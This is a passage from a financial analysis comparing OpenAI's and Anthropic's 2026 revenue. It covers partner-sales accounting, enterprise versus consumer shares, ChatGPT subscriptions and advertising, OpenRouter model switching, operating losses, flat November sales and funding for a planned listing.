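Counting partner sales in full could raise the enterprise share of OpenAI's revenue. In an invented example, OpenAI has revenue of $10 billion, half from consumers and half from companies. Of the enterprise half, $0.5 billion is OpenAI's 20% share of sales that partners made, so those sales total $2.5 billion. Counting them in full would raise enterprise revenue to $7 billion out of $12 billion, and the enterprise share from 50% to about 58%.

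Counting those partner sales at their full value of $2.5 billion, instead of $0.5 billion, raises enterprise revenue to $7 billion and total revenue to $12 billion. The enterprise share rises from 50% to 58%, even though customers' purchases are the same.

The increase depends heavily on how much the partner passes on, as the same $0.5 billion shows:

| Part of each sale that the partner passes on | Full value of partner sales | Enterprise share with full counting |
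|---|---|---|
| 20%, as on Azure before April | $2.5 billion | 58% |
| 50% | $1.0 billion | 52% |
| 84%, as with Anthropic's partners | $0.6 billion | 50.5% |

If OpenAI's new cloud deals resemble Anthropic's, the choice of method will hardly affect its enterprise share. The large increase in the first row comes from the unusually small percentage that Microsoft paid.

No figure is available for Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's models in the third quarter of 2026, but a rough estimate can start from the $1.5 billion of Azure sales implied for 2025, or about $380 million a quarter. If those sales tripled by the third quarter of 2026, as OpenAI's own quarterly revenue did compared with its 2025 average, they reached about $1.2 billion. If OpenAI's own revenue that quarter was split evenly, with $5 billion each from consumers and enterprises, adding Microsoft's sales would put the enterprise share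 at 55%.

That 55% is an estimate of organisations' share of spending on OpenAI's models. It does not measure OpenAI's enterprise revenue, because OpenAI received none of the extra $1.2 billion. But it suggests that companies were clearly the larger group of buyers, even if OpenAI's own revenue was about evenly split.

Customers can also raise OpenAI's enterprise revenue by changing where they buy. A company that moved $100 of spending from Azure to OpenAI's API added $80 to OpenAI's revenue before April, and the full $100 since then. Some of the growth in enterprise revenue may have come from such moves, but neither OpenAI nor Microsoft has published figures on them.

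### $10 billion against $16.96 billion

Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Revenue was $11.56 billion in the second quarter and $1.38 billion in the third quarter of 2025. These figures are unaudited and come from the amended securities filing of 2 November. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that the increase from the second quarter would have been about $600 million larger without price cuts and discounts.

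OpenAI's third-quarter revenue of $10 billion was about $7 billion less than Anthropic's. A person familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that net reporting would lower the company's revenue by 6% to 10%. The 7.6% that Anthropic paid its partners in 2025 falls within that range. For the third quarter, that reduction would be $1.0 billion to $1.7 billion, or 15% to 24% of the gap between the two companies.

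| Method | OpenAI | Anthropic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | $10.0 billion | $17.0 billion | $7.0 billion |
| Anthropic's cloud partners' cuts removed | $10.0 billion | $15.3–15.9 billion | $5.3–5.9 billion |
| Microsoft's 20% removed as well | $8.0 billion | $15.3–15.9 billion | $7.3–7.9 billion |
| Estimated Azure sales added to OpenAI's revenue | $11.2 billion | $17.0 billion | $5.8 billion |

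After subtracting all partners' shares, the gap is slightly wider than reported, because OpenAI gives up a larger part of its revenue than Anthropic does. The $8 billion figure is based on the assumptions that Microsoft's share applies to all of OpenAI's sales and that OpenAI has not yet reached the cap.

Anthropic has not said how much of its third-quarter revenue came through cloud providers. The share rose quickly in earlier years and may now be well above 47%. But even if every sale had gone through a partner that kept 16%, Anthropic's net revenue would have been $14.2 billion, 42% more than OpenAI's.

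The Azure estimate is much less certain because it relies on a disputed $70 billion figure that was probably an outside estimate. If partner sales made up the whole difference between that figure and OpenAI's $50 billion of annualised revenue, they were running at about $5 billion a quarter in September. Adding them would reduce the gap to $2 billion.

The two companies' growth is easier to compare than their totals, because each company counted revenue the same way in both years. Anthropic's quarterly revenue was 12 times that of a year earlier, while OpenAI's had nearly tripled. Even if Anthropic had sold everything directly in 2025 and everything through clouds in 2026, the assumption least favourable to it, its net revenue would have grown tenfold.

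Much of this growth comes from Anthropic's existing customers. According to its filing, they were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier (a net revenue retention of about 900%). About 250 customers had each brought in more than $10 million over the previous 12 months.

Anthropic's lead is even larger among corporate customers. If companies supplied 80% of its third-quarter revenue, the share Amodei gave in January, they paid about $13.6 billion, or roughly $12 billion after the cloud providers took their cut. OpenAI's enterprise revenue was about $5 billion, less than half of either figure. Its consumer business narrowed the gap in total revenue.

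## November and December 2026: reliance on subscriptions, losses and flat sales

ChatGPT subscriptions supplied a smaller share of OpenAI's revenue in late 2026 than a year earlier, but they brought in more money than ever. Consumer revenue had doubled in a year, to about $5 billion a quarter. Losing a tenth of it would have cost OpenAI $500 million in the third quarter of 2026, or 5% of its total revenue, compared with $250 million, or 7%, in the same quarter of 2025.

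Most of the increase in revenue between the second and third quarters came from companies, with only about 25% coming from consumers.

### What the 100 million subscribers include

On 2 December OpenAI told reporters that ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying subscribers. This figure is not directly comparable with February's 50 million, because it includes business plans and the earlier figure covered only consumer plans, according to Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, and Kowalski (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paid Plans*.

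OpenAI also had more than 9 million paying business users in February, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. With business users included in both totals, the number of paying users rose from about 59 million to 100 million, or roughly 70%.

The company has not said how many of the 100 million are individuals. If the number of business users doubled after February, about 82 million are individuals, and if it tripled, about 73 million are. On these assumptions, the number of individual subscribers grew by roughly half to two-thirds.

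Subscribers seem to be paying less each. In February, consumer revenue of about $15 billion a year came to $25 a month for each of 50 million subscribers. In the third quarter, after subtracting a rough allowance for advertising, it came to between $20 and $22 a month. The true average was a little higher, because the count includes some people who subscribed after the quarter ended. Still, OpenAI expected a fall when it introduced the $8 Go plan.

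Only about 8.5% of weekly users were paying in the third quarter, slightly more than in the second, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal. In February the figure was about 6.6%, including business users.

袁 points out another limit of subscriptions. Someone on the $20 Plus plan who uses ChatGPT more every month still pays $20 but costs more to serve. A day after the 100 million announcement, Brockman played down user numbers in a memo to staff. Until the company lists on the stock market, its main measure will be "time-discounted revenue", which favours projects that bring in money soon.

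### Advertising

OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. Altman had once called the idea "unsettling" and a last resort (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). The advertising business then grew quickly from almost nothing.

| Date in 2026 | Advertising revenue, annualised | Share of OpenAI's total |
|---|---|---|
| March | Just over $0.1 billion | Under 0.5% |
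| End of August | $1 billion | About 2.5% |
| November, before the holiday sales | $2 billion | 4% |
| 30 November, Cyber Monday | $3 billion | 6% |

OpenAI announced the August figure itself. Battelle (2026), in *Comparing OpenAI’s Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth*, called the announcement "thirsty" and thought the company hoped to repeat Google's rise.

Prices fell, so the growth came from showing many more ads. In June, Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI pitches ChatGPT ads at Cannes as CPM collapses* that the price of a thousand views had dropped from $60 to $25 within weeks. At $25, OpenAI has to show 2.4 times as many ads to earn the same amount. It also hired staff from Meta and released new tools for advertisers, according to The Information's *OpenAI Accelerates Ad Sprint With Meta Hires, Slashed Prices*.

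Friar gave the two latest figures at an Axios event on 3 December. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) rightly questioned whether the pace would last. According to 袁, the $3 billion is one day's sales, from Cyber Monday, scaled up to a year, and Cyber Monday is among the busiest days for online shopping in America. Sales that day were about $8.2 million, compared with $5.5 million a day at the earlier $2 billion rate. The $2 billion rate is the safer guide to sales in an ordinary month.

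Advertising revenue reduces OpenAI's reliance on subscriptions even if sales to companies stay flat. Suppose enterprise customers pay $25 billion a year, subscribers $24 billion and advertisers $1 billion. If advertising rises to $3 billion and nothing else changes, the subscription share falls from 48% to 46%. The enterprise share also falls, from 50% to 48%, because total revenue is larger. The enterprise share alone therefore doesn't measure how much OpenAI depends on subscriptions.

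Advertising still depends on ChatGPT's popularity. If people left for another chatbot, OpenAI would lose both their subscriptions and the audience for its ads.

So far, it also brings in much less per user than a subscription. The $2 billion a year works out to less than $2 for each of the 1.1 billion weekly users who don't pay, while a Go subscriber at the American price pays $96 a year.

### Whether corporate income is steadier

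Amodei argues that companies are a more reliable source of revenue than consumers, which is probably true for seats on annual contracts. An individual can cancel ChatGPT Plus in a minute, but an employer has committed to a year's payments, and switching providers would mean retraining staff or reconnecting agents to internal systems.

Under usage billing, by contrast, a customer can spend much less without cancelling anything. For example, a firm of 100 people might pay $2,500 a month for Standard seats and $7,500 for the API. If it moved half of its API work to a rival's model, its monthly bill would fall by more than a third, from $10,000 to $6,250.

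OpenAI can make some of this income more predictable by selling larger fixed allowances. The Premium seats it announced on 10 August have no five-hour usage limit, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Courts Business Users With Premium ChatGPT* (2026). Business customers pay for these seats even in months when they use them less.

Corporate revenue also depends on decisions by fewer customers. A company that spends $10 million a year brings in as much revenue as about 42,000 Plus subscribers, who are unlikely to all cancel in the same week.

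Spending can be concentrated within companies too. 袁 reports that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, corporate Claude users who did not use the company's coding agent spent less than $75 a month on average in the third quarter. The top 5% of those who did use it spent about 20 times as much. OpenAI's corporate revenue may be similarly concentrated.

Some of OpenAI's new corporate customers had already shown that they were willing to switch providers for a lower price, and they may leave OpenAI if a competitor charges less. The Wall Street Journal, as 金融界 retells it, cited outside data suggesting that companies looking for a cheaper alternative to Claude helped OpenAI win business.

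### How quickly developers change models

OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers can reach many companies' models through one API, so switching suppliers can be as simple as changing the model's name in the code. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November, accounted for 5.9% of estimated spending there in the week to 3 December. GPT-6 Astra, its predecessor from September, had 23.9% at the same point after its release. 袁 takes both figures from the tracking site 06.ai.

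Competition had become much tougher in the meantime. GPT-6 Astra had tied with Claude Fable 5.1, then Anthropic's top model, on a general test of intelligence, at 40% of the cost per task. Nineteen days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which came close to Fable 5.1 on most tasks at 40% of its API price. In its fourth week, Opus 5.5 accounted for 33.4% of spending on OpenRouter. Google released Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October, initially at a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's token prices.

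These figures are good evidence that some developers switch within weeks, but corporate buyers as a whole probably move more slowly. People who use OpenRouter have chosen a service that makes switching easy. Large companies often buy from OpenAI directly or through a cloud provider, under contracts that may last a year. OpenRouter's figures also leave out ChatGPT seats.

The comparison also covers one model at a time. A developer who kept using GPT-6 Astra, or who chose the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, would lower GPT-6.2 Astra's share while still paying OpenAI. OpenAI's total revenue also stayed flat, when it would have dropped sharply if corporate sales had fallen by three-quarters, as the OpenRouter figures did.

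### A larger loss and a better margin

OpenAI's adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third, but its adjusted operating margin improved from -150% to -109% because revenue grew faster than costs.

OpenAI's costs, calculated by adding its loss to its revenue, rose 24% between the second and third quarters, from $16.8 billion to $20.9 billion. Revenue grew by almost 50%, but that $3.3 billion increase was smaller than the $4.1 billion increase in costs, so the loss grew by $0.8 billion. OpenAI lost $1.50 for each dollar of sales in the second quarter and $1.09 in the third, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026).

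Landymore gives a larger third-quarter operating loss of $13.5 billion, which includes employees' pay in company shares. The adjusted loss of $10.9 billion leaves out this pay, which 金融界 reports was $2.6 billion in the quarter. Paying staff in shares uses no cash, but it is a cost to existing shareholders, who then own a smaller part of the company. With share pay included, the margin was -135%.

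OpenAI had an operating loss of $9.3 billion in the first quarter, including more than $2.3 billion of stock pay, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Adjusted operating loss | Adjusted margin | Operating loss with stock pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $5.7 billion | About $7 billion | About -120% | $9.3 billion |
| Second | $6.7 billion | $10.1 billion | -150% | No figure |
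| Third | $10.0 billion | $10.9 billion | -109% | $13.5 billion |

The adjusted loss for the first quarter is calculated by excluding only stock pay. On that basis, the margin was a little better in the third quarter than in the first, and much of the reported improvement was a recovery from a weak second quarter.

These reports don't show whether corporate customers or consumers are more profitable for OpenAI. The closest figure is OpenAI's overall gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service. The Decoder puts it at 39% in the first quarter, up from 33%.

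Consumers provided about 60% of revenue at the time, so a gross margin of 39% could mean margins of 25% on consumer sales and 60% on enterprise sales. It could equally mean 52% and 20%. An even split of revenue between the two would raise the overall margin to about 43% in the first case but lower it to 36% in the second.

Either the consumer or the enterprise business could be responsible for the losses. Free users cost money to serve, and if OpenAI counts that cost against the consumer business, consumer margins will look poor. Enterprise margins may also be poor, because agents use a lot of computing power and OpenAI cut its prices for companies over the summer. Growth in enterprise revenue is therefore not evidence that OpenAI is closer to making a profit.

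### Flat sales in October and November

The Wall Street Journal reported on 3 December that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier. It cited several unnamed people, one of whom said the figure was about 20% below the company's internal forecast. In *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*, a Korean account of the report, 박 (2026) writes that neither individuals nor companies had increased their spending as much as OpenAI hoped.

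This shortfall fits the earlier report that OpenAI expected $70 billion by the end of the year. To grow steadily from $50 billion to $70 billion over three months, revenue would have had to rise about 12% a month, reaching about $62.5 billion by the end of November. The actual $50 billion is about 20% below that. To reach $70 billion on time, revenue would have to grow by 40% in December alone.

The figures show a pause in growth, though Landymore describes them as declining. Some parts of the business may still have shrunk. Advertising probably added about $1 billion to annualized revenue over those two months, so if the total really was unchanged, subscriptions and corporate sales together fell by about the same amount. That fall would be only 2% of revenue, and rounding could account for it.

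People who spoke to the Journal blamed the weak reception of GPT-6.2. 袁 reports that the investor Matt Shumer, who tested the model early, found it almost unusable for very complex tasks. The developer Theo Browne published a long letter saying he hated it. Browne preferred Opus 5.5 for coding but praised GPT-6.2's ability to operate a computer. Forlini quotes these remarks without naming him. On launch day, Altman conceded that OpenAI had a lot of work to do to make the model easier to use.

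GPT-6.2 cannot fully explain the two flat months, because it came out nearly seven weeks into them. It may explain why sales did not pick up in late November, but competition from Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 is a better explanation for October.

The starting point may also have been unusually high. OpenAI reportedly projects part of its annualised revenue from recent use, and in late September many customers were trying GPT-6 for the first time. If some of them cut back in October, OpenAI would have needed new business to replace that spending before the total could grow.

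A general fall in demand for AI is unlikely. 袁 reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $71 billion to $81 billion in October. Anthropic counts the full value of sales made through partners, but that could account for only a small part of the $10 billion increase.

In the statements that Forlini and 박 quote, OpenAI does not dispute the $50 billion. The company said it was in the "very early stages" of realising the technology's economic potential, that its advertising business was growing rapidly, and that cybersecurity offered significant new opportunities. It also said, correctly, that its enterprise run rate had doubled in the third quarter, but that was before growth stopped.

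Quarterly revenue can rise even when annualised revenue is flat. At a steady $50 billion a year, OpenAI would book $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter, 25% more than in the third, because sales were much lower in July than in September. If annualised revenue had grown to $70 billion during the fourth quarter, OpenAI would have booked nearly $15 billion.

If adjusted costs rise by another $4.1 billion in the fourth quarter, they will reach $25 billion. With revenue of $12.5 billion, the adjusted loss would also be $12.5 billion, and the margin would improve again, to -100%. If OpenAI had met its sales forecast with the same costs, the loss would have fallen to about $10 billion.

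### Cash, funding and the listing

OpenAI said it had more than $130 billion in cash at the end of September. At the end of March it had held more than $73 billion in cash and securities. Most of the increase presumably came from the $122 billion funding round it announced in March.

According to 袁, OpenAI now expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026, $20 billion more than it had planned, while its revenue forecast has risen by only about $5 billion. 袁 also gives a forecast of another $40 billion for 2027. At that rate, the company's cash would last about three years. But OpenAI has also promised to buy about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, almost six times the cash it holds, so it needs either much higher revenue or much more outside money.

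OpenAI's forecast of $105 billion in revenue for 2027, three times the 2026 total, depends on growth resuming quickly. If annualised revenue is still $50 billion at the start of the year, it would have to grow by about 12% every month, a rate OpenAI failed to achieve in October and November, and reach roughly $190 billion by December.

Raising money has become harder for OpenAI. In September the company wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Investors were not willing to put in that much, so it lowered the target to $20 billion and the valuation to $1.25 trillion. By 6 November it had raised about $11 billion and had to give investors more time.

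Forlini suggests that slowing revenue could be one reason the funding round struggled. The round was already struggling before the December reports, but investors may have seen sales figures earlier than the public. They could also invest in Anthropic instead, which raised nearly $120 billion through its listing and a private share sale at the same time.

The missing $9 billion is only 7% of OpenAI's cash, so the company doesn't urgently need it. The lower valuation matters more because it affects what OpenAI can expect when it sells shares to the public. OpenAI is preparing to list in the first half of 2027, according to 袁, and none of the December reports says it has postponed the plan. Two investors told the Financial Times that if market sentiment doesn't improve soon, OpenAI may have to list at less than $1.25 trillion.
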